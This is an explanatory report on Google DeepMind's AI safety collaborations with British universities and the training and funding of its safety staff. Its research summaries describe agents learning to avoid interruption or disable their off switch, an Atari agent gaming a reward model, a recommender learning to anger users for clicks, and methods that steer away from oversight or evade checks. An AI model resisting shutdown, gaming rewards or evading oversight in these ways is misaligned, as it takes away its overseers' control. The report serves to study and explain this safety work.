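Alignment researchers have reason to dislike a rule that covers papers on product weaknesses, since much of their work is finding weaknesses. The August 2026 debate paper is some evidence against the worst fears about the rule. It came out after the rules were tightened, and in it Kenton and colleagues say that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without restrictions on the players. But that problem concerns an experimental method, not a product on sale, and outsiders would not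 see any papers that the company blocked.

Jurowetzki and colleagues open with the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google Brain's work on AI ethics and lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google Brain merged with DeepMind more than two years later.

Tom Hurd, founder of Zeki Data, notes that DeepMind's loss of staff coincided with the tighter publication rules. The two may be connected, but current and former staff also told Nolan about rivals' pay, low morale and shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and that "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

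In the spring of 2025 the press reported that non-compete clauses kept some of DeepMind's British staff from joining a rival for up to a year while the company went on paying them. These reports are hard to check because no contract has become public, and it is unclear how long the clauses run or how many people have signed one. A year away from such a fast-moving field would be hardest on people whose only job is at the company. A professor with a shared post could presumably spend the year at her university, and might return to teaching.

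## Research on AI safety done jointly with British universities

Most holders of DeepMind's chairs and fellowships were free to work on safety, but hardly any did. The company's joint safety research with British universities usually came about when one of its researchers wrote a paper with an academic, while each was still paid by their own employer. This work would not normally appear as a donation in DeepMind's accounts.

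### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded at Oxford in 2005 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had one of the first academic groups on AI safety. In 2016 it began holding monthly seminars with DeepMind. FHI described them as a way to deepen an existing collaboration. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind was working with FHI's Stuart Armstrong on how to interrupt a learning machine safely, and with FHI's Jan Leike on the theory of idealised agents.

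No figure has been found for the cost of the seminars, but a monthly meeting between London and Oxford needs little more than a room and some train tickets. Salaries were the larger expense, and DeepMind paid Orseau's. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) gives Armstrong's title as Alexander Tamas Fellow, and the joint paper's acknowledgements include Tamas, so Tamas, a private donor, presumably paid Armstrong's salary.

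Leike's path is the clearest case of someone moving from FHI to DeepMind's safety work, but FHI was only partly responsible for it. He became interested in AI safety around 2012, during his master's degree, then did a PhD in Australia with Marcus Hutter on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run. His paper with Orseau studied Thompson sampling, in which an agent unsure what world it is in picks one possibility at random, favouring the likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. The paper won the best student paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Leike later described a result of this kind as part of his thesis, so a project that FHI listed as joint work with DeepMind probably began as Australian doctoral research.

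By December 2019 Jan Leike was leading DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three in its technical AGI safety group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The other two teams studied agents' incentives and how existing agents make decisions. Asked in the interview whether he had gone to DeepMind after his PhD, Leike said that was basically right and didn't mention the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), so he probably spent only a short time at FHI.

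DeepMind changed how Leike worked. He had chosen theory because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Then deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, began to succeed at hard games, and very little theory explained it, so he moved to experiments. His team worked on reward modelling, in which a person judges an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict those judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions. In one Atari game the agent learned to stand next to a spider, start firing and turn away, because the reward model rewarded shots that looked about to hit. The team found that continued human feedback during training fixed the problem. Leike left for OpenAI in 2021 and moved to Anthropic in 2024, so DeepMind's rivals have benefited from his work since.

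### How an interruption can teach a robot the wrong lesson

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the highest numerical reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied what happens when a person repeatedly interrupts the agent while it is still learning.

Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for staying inside and sorting boxes, or 1 for going outside and carrying boxes in, which is the more important job. Without interruptions, it learns to go outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside is now worth about 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for staying inside. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner never changed the rewards and doesn't want it there. For the same reason,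 a more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, the robot would have data only from dry days and learn nothing about rain.

They solve the problem in two steps. In the first, an interruption becomes a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour. When the operator presses the button, a separate set of instructions (the interruption policy) chooses the robot's actions, such as stopping or coming inside. The training data then look as if the robot had decided to come in by itself:

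chance of an action = θ × I × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

I is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is an upper limit on how reliably an interruption takes effect.

The second step depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table with an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every step, the program moves one entry a little towards a target, and the two methods differ only in that target:

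Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the **best** next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the agent **actually takes**

γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot has just gone outside when it starts to rain. The best action there is to carry a box, worth 1, but the interruption makes the robot come in, worth 0. Q-learning updates its estimate for going outside with the 1, whatever the robot was made to do. Sarsa uses the 0. If half the days are wet, Sarsa's estimate for being outside settles near 0.5 (ignoring γ and everything that happens later), and the robot prefers to sort boxes.

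Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change to its update, which now uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the agent was forced to take. The interruption therefore does not enter the calculation. They call this version Safe Sarsa.

In a second example in the paper, an agent avoids its operator. With γ at 0.5, the agent can earn 1 per step in a place where the operator sometimes interrupts it, or 0.9 per step in a place where nobody does. Without interruptions, the first choice is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 and the second 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. If an interruption succeeds at least half the time, the first choice is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore chooses the 0.9 reward and never goes where the operator can interrupt it.

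### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers Q-learning, and a companion result covers Safe Sarsa. In the long run, an agent that has been interrupted many times chooses as well, when left alone, as one that was never interrupted. The paper assumes that the operator has given the agent the right rewards, though most of alignment deals with cases where this assumption fails.

The proof also assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. This rules out permanent mistakes, such as a robot driving off a cliff, even though preventing them is a main reason for having an emergency stop.

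The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if someone always stops it in the same place. So θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it slowly. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, θ is 1 − c ÷ √n after n visits to a situation, where c is at most 1. With c at 1, the stop button would still have a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit. A smaller c makes failures rarer, but a factory manager would probably want a button that works every time from the start.

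They then drop the assumption that the world is finite and prove a weaker result, which holds on average over time, for an ideal agent in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its reward. It shows that such resistance isn't inevitable in principle, but nobody can build this agent, and the result doesn't establish whether the agents people do build will have the property.

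Ignoring interruptions also has drawbacks. The robot that acts as if nobody will ever stop it again goes out on every wet day, and someone has to fetch it each time. It also has no reason to keep its off switch working, so it might accidentally break the switch if that were the quickest way to a box. Orseau and Armstrong left open the related problem of scheduled interruptions. If the operator turns the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down what it is carrying first, which requires it to expect the interruption.

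### What became of interruptibility

Newspapers called the work "Google's big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objected that a kill switch is technically easy to install, and that the hard part is training an agent not to avoid it. The paper extended safe interruptibility to several agents learning at the same time.

Orseau told the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2016 that FHI and DeepMind would no doubt work together again. They did, and in 2020 he, Armstrong, Leike and Shane Legg published a paper on the pitfalls of learning a reward function while acting on it. But by then much of the work on interruption had moved into DeepMind.

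*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), whose eight authors all worked at DeepMind, presents a set of small test environments, one of which has an off switch. In that environment, the agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. On the way it must cross a cell that stops it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first detouring over a button that disables the interruption.

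Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button makes it 15. Pressing the button earns 50 − 15 = 35. Leaving it alone earns 40 half the time and about −100 the other half, an average of about −30. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore press the button and disable its own off switch. A hidden second score records whether the agent behaved as its designers wanted. Leike and his colleagues tested two leading agents on the whole suite and reported that neither solved it satisfactorily. The guarantee for Q-learning wouldn't have helped with the off switch, because it requires the operator to take over the agent's choice of action, and the interruption here holds the agent in place instead.

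In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) widened the question to any difference between the action an agent chooses and the one it carries out, including differences caused by an operator's veto or a worn motor. Eric Langlois was at the University of Toronto and DeepMind, and Tom Everitt was at DeepMind.

Earlier DeepMind experiments had suggested that off-policy methods, which can learn about one way of behaving while following another, would ignore interruptions, while on-policy methods, which learn the value of what the agent is doing, would respond to them. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction doesn't predict the outcome. Sarsa is on-policy, but one way of generalising it, Safe Sarsa, matches Q-learning, which is off-policy. Methods that test whole strategies and keep the highest scorers respond most strongly. They can learn to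 steer towards places with less oversight, or to choose actions that a check will miss.

A developer can choose an algorithm that won't learn to resist its supervisor, but such an agent won't learn to protect itself from damage either, because it plans as if its motors will always carry out the actions it chooses.

The term "interruptibility" now covers more than a property of learning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists it as a principle and defines it as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning. This approach doesn't rely on the agent's learning, whereas the 2016 remedy changed what the agent learned from being stopped.

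The change makes sense for agents built on language models. Developers do most of the training before an agent is used, so stopping it in use doesn't by itself teach it anything. The greater worry is that the agent will work out for itself that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. But if a company later trains a new model on records of the old one's work, including interruptions, the warehouse problem could come back.

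### The Causal Incentives Working Group

The longest-running of these collaborations is the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Everitt and FHI's Ryan Carey founded it in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and Toronto. Researchers at Imperial joined later. The group built on DeepMind's existing work on incentives, which Everitt, Legg and others had written about in 2019.

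Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, which contains no numbers. A circle stands for a fact about the world, a square for the agent's decision and a diamond for what the agent is rewarded for. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and an arrow from a circle to the square means that the agent can see that fact before deciding.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a program that picks posts for a website and earns reward for clicks. The user's opinions affect what she clicks on, and the posts affect her opinions. The diagram therefore contains this path:

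posts → user's later opinions → clicks

Suppose a user, as she is now, would click five times on either a calm post or an angry one, but the angry post would also leave her in a mood to click twice more on whatever comes next. A program rewarded for clicks gets 7 for the angry post and 5 for the calm one, so it learns to make her angry, even though nobody told it to change her opinions.

Everitt and his colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Both posts now earn 5, and the user's later opinions no longer affect the reward. The program still has a reason to find posts she likes. This works only if the separate model accurately predicts what the original user would do. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts have already made angry, its predictions will reflect the effects of that manipulation.

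The paper covers four kinds of incentive and gives a test for each based on the arrows in the diagram. The tests for response incentives and value of control begin by deleting arrows into the decision that carry no useful information.

| Incentive | Question | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent gain from knowing X before it decides? | X would tell it something about its reward that its other observations don't |
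| Response incentive | Will the best decision change when X changes? | A path runs from X to the decision, after the deletion |
| Value of control | Would the agent gain from setting X itself? | A path runs from X to the reward, after the deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Would the agent gain by using its decision to influence X? | A path runs from the decision through X to the reward |

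The tests are mathematically sound and complete, at least for an agent that makes the best possible decision. If a diagram fails the test, the incentive can't exist whatever the numbers are. If it passes, some set of numbers produces the incentive, though others may not.

A response incentive can be good or bad. A designer wants an agent to respond to its shutdown button, but doesn't want a program that predicts students' grades to respond to their race. In another example from the paper, race affects which school a student attends, and school affects grades. A predictor that uses the school as an input has an incentive to respond to race even if race is not an input. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive but probably makes the predictions less accurate.

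Everitt and his colleagues acknowledge three limits. The diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger, using it requires knowing the causal structure first, and the tests cover only a single decision. The last limit matters less than it seems, because choosing an entire strategy can count as one decision. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives a system already has. Its own aim is to install incentives in a running agent and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes.

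DeepMind doesn't seem to have paid for the academics' share of *Agent Incentives*, though it contributed its own staff's time. The paper's acknowledgements list the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and Canada's science research council, which presumably supported Carey and Langlois respectively. DeepMind did employ Carey as an intern from July to October 2022, just after he left FHI, according to his CV. By then he was a doctoral student in Oxford's statistics department.

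### The group's later results

The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 20 papers on its website, including two that later work replaced. Everitt is an author of 18 of them. The group has had members at several universities but has depended heavily on Everitt, a DeepMind employee.

Many of the papers give checkable definitions of words used loosely in alignment debates. For example, Francis Rhys Ward and Francesca Toni of Imperial worked with Everitt to define deception and tested the definition on language models. Another paper defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself. Its designer chose its settings with their effects in mind, but the thermostat wouldn't change them if the heater began to cool the room.

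Jonathan Richens and Everitt, from the same group, proved in 2024 that an agent can cope with a wide range of changes to its surroundings only if it has learned how cause and effect work there.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, went further and showed how to extract an agent's knowledge from its behaviour. Suppose someone gives a maintenance robot a choice between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer. A competent robot attempts whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals something about the odds. By posing many either-or goals of this kind, an observer can recover the probability P that an action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

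√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the longest chain of subgoals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an event with a 50% chance and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 with chains of 51 subgoals and 0.05 with chains of 201. This could help an overseer check what an agent expects its actions to do. The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can see in full, which rules out most real workplaces, and the method recovers nothing from an agent that plans only one step ahead.

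That paper has four authors, all of whom gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Like the work on debate, this research began as a shared project and moved inside the company, though the collaboration didn't stop at once. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two recent attempts to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Matt MacDermott, then at Imperial, led the 2024 measure, with Everitt among his co-authors. It measures how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system is pursuing some goal. Everitt led the 2025 measure, which takes a model's abilities into account to distinguish a weak model that is trying hard from a strong one that isn't. He and his colleagues found that goal-directedness differs from performance and carries over from one task to another.

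### Yarin Gal's group and semantic entropy

Sebastian Farquhar wrote a 2022 paper on incentives with Carey and Everitt, about how to reward a system for a result without rewarding it for manipulating people to achieve it. He also belonged to another Oxford laboratory, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group under Yarin Gal, and worked at DeepMind while keeping an Oxford affiliation.

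The group's best-known safety paper, published in Nature in June 2024 by Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Gal, presented a way to detect when a language model is making up an answer. All four signed it as Oxford researchers. According to a note in the paper, Farquhar worked for Google DeepMind and Kuhn for OpenAI, but both wrote it under their university affiliation. A publicly funded Turing AI Fellowship supported Gal.

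They call the made-up answers confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that the model might give a different one if asked again. Their method asks again. It collects ten answers to the same question, with some randomness, and groups them by meaning. "The Danube" and "It's the Danube" belong together because each implies the other. Then it calculates the entropy, a measure of how spread out the groups are:

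semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one doesn't, it is about 0.33. If the answers split four, three, two and one, it is about 1.28, and the model is probably guessing. Grouping matters because ordinary entropy counts two wordings of the same answer as disagreement.

The team tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real web searches and arithmetic word problems, using six versions of the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. They scored it by how often a wrong answer received a higher entropy than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

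| Method | Average score over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal signals | 0.687 |

They also broke 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had the model answer questions about each claim several times. Their method again beat the alternatives they tried. It needs no labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so it can work on subjects it hasn't been prepared for.

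Semantic entropy misses any error that a model makes consistently. If the training data contain a popular myth, the model repeats it every time and the entropy is 0. It also misses the errors of a model that has learned to lie for reward, a case that the paper explicitly excludes and that alignment researchers worry about most. By the test used for the chairs, work on semantic entropy is therefore AI safety research but not alignment research.

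Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing this method needs. Generating ten answers takes far more computing than generating one, so Kossen, Gal and others trained probes on a model's internal signals to estimate the entropy while the model writes a single answer. These probes lost some accuracy but worked better on unfamiliar subjects than probes trained directly to predict errors.

In a 2025 test on questions from a British examination for specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology, semantic entropy scored about 0.76, against 0.62 for a simpler measure of the model's confidence. But the grouping step worked properly in only about 30% of cases, apparently because medical answers are harder to sort by meaning. Kossen and Gal co-wrote the paper, so the test wasn't independent. A score of 0.76 means about one comparison in four comes out the wrong way round, too often for a doctor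 to rely on the method alone.

### Which links survive in 2026

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. There is no sign that DeepMind was involved. FHI's link with DeepMind had already weakened when Carey left in July 2022 and Armstrong left to co-found the company Aligned AI.

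The Causal Incentives Working Group has outlived FHI, but it's unclear how active it is. In April 2025, its website listed nothing newer than 2024. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends causal methods to groups that act together. Hammond is apparently Lewis Hammond, who joined the working group as an Oxford student. The paper cites the group's earlier work, but none of its three authors appears to work for Google DeepMind. Orseau and Richens co-authored a February 2026 paper on world models in language models, which *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites. Researchers on both the DeepMind and university sides are still publishing, but no joint paper from 2026 has been found.

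Farquhar is the strongest remaining link with Gal's group, though he is now based at DeepMind and it isn't clear whether he still has an Oxford title. He wrote the safety team's July 2026 summary with Rohin Shah. In 2023 Gal became research director of the government taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute. The institute works on safety full-time and gives him a second partner outside the university.

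## Where the London safety researchers studied and who paid for it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, lists Farquhar among its 30 authors. No public roster of the London safety teams has turned up, so this list is the best starting point for counting where the company's safety researchers trained. All 30 were at Google DeepMind, though one has since left. The paper doesn't give their degrees, funders or offices. Some probably work in California, and a few are executives or policy staff.

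### The count

An author counts as tied to DeepMind here if the company paid for one of the author's degrees or employed the author's supervisor at the time. Either tie must come before the job.

| Group | Authors | Who |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind paid for a degree | 0 | |
| Supervisor worked for DeepMind | 0 | |
| Trained at a British university, neither tie found | 3 | Samuel Albanie, Sebastian Farquhar, Neel Nanda |
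| Trained elsewhere | 1 | Shane Legg |
| Not placed | 26 | |

Training records are known for only four of the 30 authors so far. Many of the other 26 probably have a thesis or personal website that would quickly show where they studied, but some biographies won't help. The Foresight Institute's biography of Séb Krier, for example, lists work as a lawyer, at the British government's Office for AI and at Stanford, but no degree. The number of authors with a tie to DeepMind funding could be anything from none to 26, or slightly more if one of the three British-trained authors had DeepMind money that hasn't come to light.

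Four records are too few to show that ties are rare. Suppose three of the 30 authors really had one. If somebody checks n authors at random,

chance of missing all three = (30 − n)(29 − n)(28 − n) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28)

This chance is still 64% after four checks and falls below 5% only after 19. The four known records also aren't a random sample, because well-known people have more biographies online, and Legg co-founded the company, so nobody recruited him from a university.

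Nanda leads the company's interpretability team. He finished a degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020, according to VoiceRank's apparently machine-written summary of an interview with him. If it was a first degree, DeepMind's awards wouldn't have covered it, because they were for master's and PhD students. Cambridge had a DeepMind Professor by then, but in computer science.

Albanie began his doctorate at Oxford in 2014, three years before DeepMind started its scholarships. He studied at the AIMS CDT, a publicly funded centre for doctoral training in autonomous machines, and Andrea Vedaldi supervised him. Vedaldi's posts are at Oxford and Meta, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, so Albanie doesn't belong in the second group. But a count based on supervisors and funders leaves out his department's links to DeepMind. The department, engineering science, shared the company's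 seven-figure gift of 2014, and Zisserman worked there while also working part-time for DeepMind.

Albanie stayed at Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher, became an assistant professor at Cambridge and then left for Google DeepMind, which had already endowed a chair at Cambridge. He works there on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, according to MATS's *Samuel Albanie*.

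### Who publishes their funders

Researchers' biographies usually name a university and often a supervisor, but rarely say who paid. Doctoral theses are a better source, since many students thank their funders at the front. Of the theses by safety staff with a documented path, Lewis Smith's *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the clearest account of its funding. Smith, who isn't among the 30 authors, credits "funding via the AIMS CDT" and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and gives a grant number. Oxford's repository record lists the same number in its funder field, so anyone can check the claim without reading the thesis.

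Public money is by far the most likely source of Smith's funding, because he names no company. A little doubt remains because company money can also reach students through a mostly publicly funded centre. Vitaly Kurin, another student at the same centre, had a Samsung studentship, which he described as having "no strings attached".

Farquhar does not mention a funder in the personal acknowledgements of his thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022). He belonged to a different centre for doctoral training, in cyber security, so public money is again the likelier source of his funding.

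Some people at Google DeepMind who work outside safety publish their funders. Engelcke, who works on robots and agents there, reports that a public studentship and a Google studentship funded his Oxford PhD. His is the closest documented case of the company's wider group paying for a future employee's doctorate.

### Two people from one Oxford laboratory

Smith and Farquhar took the same route, a doctorate under Yarin Gal and then a job on Google DeepMind's safety team. OATML's *Yarin Gal*, on the laboratory's website, gives his posts at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute, and none at DeepMind. (Gal's own PhD, at Cambridge, had a Google fellowship, so there is a tie one generation back.)

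Smith studied physics at Manchester and was in the laboratory from 2017 to 2022, according to OATML's *Lewis Smith*. He then trained large models at the start-up Cohere and afterwards joined the company's interpretability team in London. His thesis is about getting a neural network to give low confidence when its predictions are unreliable. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs should ideally give low confidence for both when shown a teapot. But the features that distinguish the teapot can disappear as the image passes through the network's layers, so that the network represents it almost exactly as it represents a cat and reports a cat with high confidence. Smith calls this feature collapse.

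One remedy he studied is to limit how far the network can shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs:

a × (distance between inputs) ≤ (distance inside the network) ≤ b × (distance between inputs)

When *a* is above zero, a teapot that is far from every cat in the training data stays far from them inside the network. The last layer is designed to fall back to "don't know" as that distance grows. Smith also proved that his method's left-hand limit can't hold for a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers, as most image classifiers do. The method still worked in his tests, and he spent a chapter of the thesis on why.

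This is safety research by the test used for the chairs, though it isn't alignment research. Someone who has spent five years studying what information networks keep and lose between layers would clearly be useful to an interpretability team. On the available evidence, British taxpayers paid for training that benefited DeepMind.

Farquhar was interested in the risks of AI before his doctorate. According to Future Impact's *Meet our project leads!*, a page about a research programme he helped with, he worked at the consultancy McKinsey and then led the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the charity Centre for Effective Altruism that brought Oxford research to policymakers. OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar* adds that his earlier policy work included biosafety and AI. He then studied approximation in Bayesian neural networks, which assign probabilities to their internal settings,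 held a research fellowship at Christ Church and joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022. OATML dates his association with the laboratory from 2017 to 2025, so his Oxford title has probably lapsed.

He and Leike are the only people here who went from an FHI project to DeepMind's safety work, and it took him several years and a change of profession. FHI may have done more to turn him towards AI risk than any DeepMind money could have, since he worked on the subject there before becoming a machine learning researcher.

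Farquhar and Smith had a set of acquaintances in common. They thank each other in their theses, and Farquhar also thanks Everitt, who was already at DeepMind. By the time Smith left Cohere, a former colleague from his laboratory was on the safety team. Nobody has said that Farquhar recommended Smith or that Everitt recommended Farquhar, but people often hear about jobs through acquaintances, and this doesn't require the company to fund scholarships.

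Farquhar continued to co-supervise students with Gal after he joined DeepMind. Anyone he supervised from 2022 onwards would fall into the second group if they later joined the company, even though they would be doing the same kind of doctorate as Smith in the same laboratory.

### Interns and employees who are also students

An internship pays a student a salary for a few months but does not fund the degree, so it fits none of the four groups. It may still matter more than a scholarship, because the company sees the student's work and the student learns what the company is like.

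Ankush Gupta interned at DeepMind in London during his doctorate at the AIMS CDT and joined the company afterwards. Sasha Slater, also at the AIMS CDT, interned at DeepMind through contacts the centre had helped to provide, then took a research job at Meta. Ryan Carey interned at DeepMind in 2022 as he left FHI. Another intern, Isabella Duan, took a first degree at UCL, worked at Google DeepMind on ways to assess the social impact of advanced models, and is now at the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit. None of the four has a documented job on DeepMind's safety team.

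Chandler Smith, an Oxford doctoral student, is a current example of how loosely a student's subject can match the placement. He works on the risks of several AI systems acting together and on AI control, which means keeping a system safe even if it has bad aims. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, funds his scholarship. Foresight Institute's *Chandler Smith* lists him as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, but on its Discovery team. He could easily end up in safety work there, or at one of several organisations that want the same skills.

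Some people, such as Mihaela Rosca in Deisenroth's group, start the job before the degree. Julian Jacobs is both a Google DeepMind researcher and an Oxford PhD student in political economy, studying the political effects of new technology. His biography doesn't say whether his PhD is part-time.

Noah Siegel is the only one of these who works on alignment, if the doctoral student in Deisenroth's group is the same man as the debate researcher. He was already publishing with the safety team in 2024, before Deisenroth seems to have joined the company, so Deisenroth's post there can't explain his job. A count that ignored dates would wrongly credit it to the company's ties with UCL.

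### Students with ties who went elsewhere

Students with a clear tie to the company mostly ended up outside its safety team. One of de Freitas's doctoral students at Oxford helped build LipNet, which recognises speech partly from the movements of a speaker's mouth. The research team then joined DeepMind, according to an interview on the University of Oxford's website. De Freitas was already on the company's payroll, and there is no mention of the student working on safety there. Cong Lu, at the AIMS CDT, had two supervisors, one of whom was Yee Whye Teh, who holds posts at both Oxford and Google DeepMind. Lu went on to a postdoctoral post in Canada.

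The AIMS CDT's website has short accounts by 34 former students, the nearest thing to a sample for estimating how many went to DeepMind. Gupta and Leonard Berrada wrote that they were going there, and Albanie joined later, making at least three of 34, or 9%. Of the three, only Albanie is known to work on safety. Jan Brauner, whose thesis was partly about AI safety, went to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models. Others went to Meta, Twitter, Shell and a wildlife research centre, and many stayed in universities. The true figure for DeepMind is probably higher, because the centre chose whom to feature, Smith isn't on the page, and most students wrote their accounts just as they finished.

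The safety team has mostly trained people outside the universities' degree programmes. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, name seven colleagues who had mentored researchers in the MATS programme. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he alone has about 50 former scholars, as many people as the whole team had in 2024 by the largest estimate. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that many of the team's alumni work full-time on safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. They give no numbers, and they were trying to recruit people. If many people from a programme built entirely around safety go to other employers, a general machine learning scholarship would probably be no better at retaining them.

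### Why a British degree proves so little

Even if all 26 unplaced authors had British degrees, it would still be unclear whether DeepMind's money had contributed to their studies.

The jobs are in London. When Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah were hiring in 2022, they considered applicants from abroad on equal terms if they would move there, according to a summary of *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022). Moving is much easier for somebody who already lives in Oxford. Any London employer would normally have a high share of staff with British degrees, so the fair comparison is with the company's other research staff there. If half of them and half of the safety team trained in Britain, the safety team's share would show nothing about the company's ties to British universities.

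Even a degree from a British university where DeepMind funds students doesn't show that DeepMind paid for it. Aneesh Pappu took master's degrees at UCL and Cambridge, both of which had DeepMind scholarships, and later did research on privacy at Google DeepMind. But he had a Marshall Scholarship, a British government award for Americans, according to Stanford Law School's *Aneesh Pappu*. He has since gone to Stanford for a PhD.

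It is hard to tell whether DeepMind's funding brought people to its safety team, because the company and the universities look for the same people. Suppose 100 students are good enough for the team, DeepMind funds 40 of them, and one in ten joins whether funded or not. The team then has four scholars and six others, so 40% of it has held DeepMind money, although the money changed nobody's career. If funding instead doubles a student's chance of joining, the team has eight scholars and six others. The share rises to 57%, and four people are there because of the money. An outsider who saw only one of these percentages couldn't tell which case it came from without knowing how many students the company funded and how many equally good ones it didn't, and neither number is public.

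Many of these people would have come to AI safety anyway. Leike and Farquhar, for example, both took it up before they joined DeepMind. In the 2026 hiring notice, Farquhar and Shah ask for "mission alignment", meaning that recruits should already think AGI might come soon and might be an existential threat. Applicants whose earlier jobs don't show this have to explain the change of direction.

The team also doesn't insist on the degrees that DeepMind's scholarships pay for. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a listing for a London post, calls for a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years of work in software or machine learning. Applicants can use coding agents, AI programs that write software, in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most applicants who don't use them to fail. Someone with three years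 at a start-up could be a better candidate than a new master's graduate.

DeepMind could fill senior safety posts without its British academic ties. Legg and Leike both took their doctorates abroad, and Anca Dragan, who heads the wider safety and alignment organisation, is an associate professor at Berkeley. DeepMind's British scholarships can't have produced any of the three, who between them have had as much say over its safety work as anyone. The British ties may still have helped at more junior levels.

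There is a better case for ties that involve working together. Farquhar discussed research with Everitt during his doctorate, and wrote a paper with Everitt and Carey in the year he joined DeepMind. If he hadn't known anyone at the company, he might well have gone to another laboratory or stayed at Oxford, but he would probably still have worked on AI safety. The tie would then have determined who employed him, which matters a great deal to Google DeepMind and much less to anyone who wants more safety researchers.

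Google could test some of this with the CVs it presumably has from past applicants, since scholars would normally list a DeepMind scholarship. It could compare how often scholars and similar applicants without the scholarship applied for safety posts, and how often it hired them. This comparison would miss students who left the field for lack of a scholarship and never applied.

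## Whether the funding changed what academics work on

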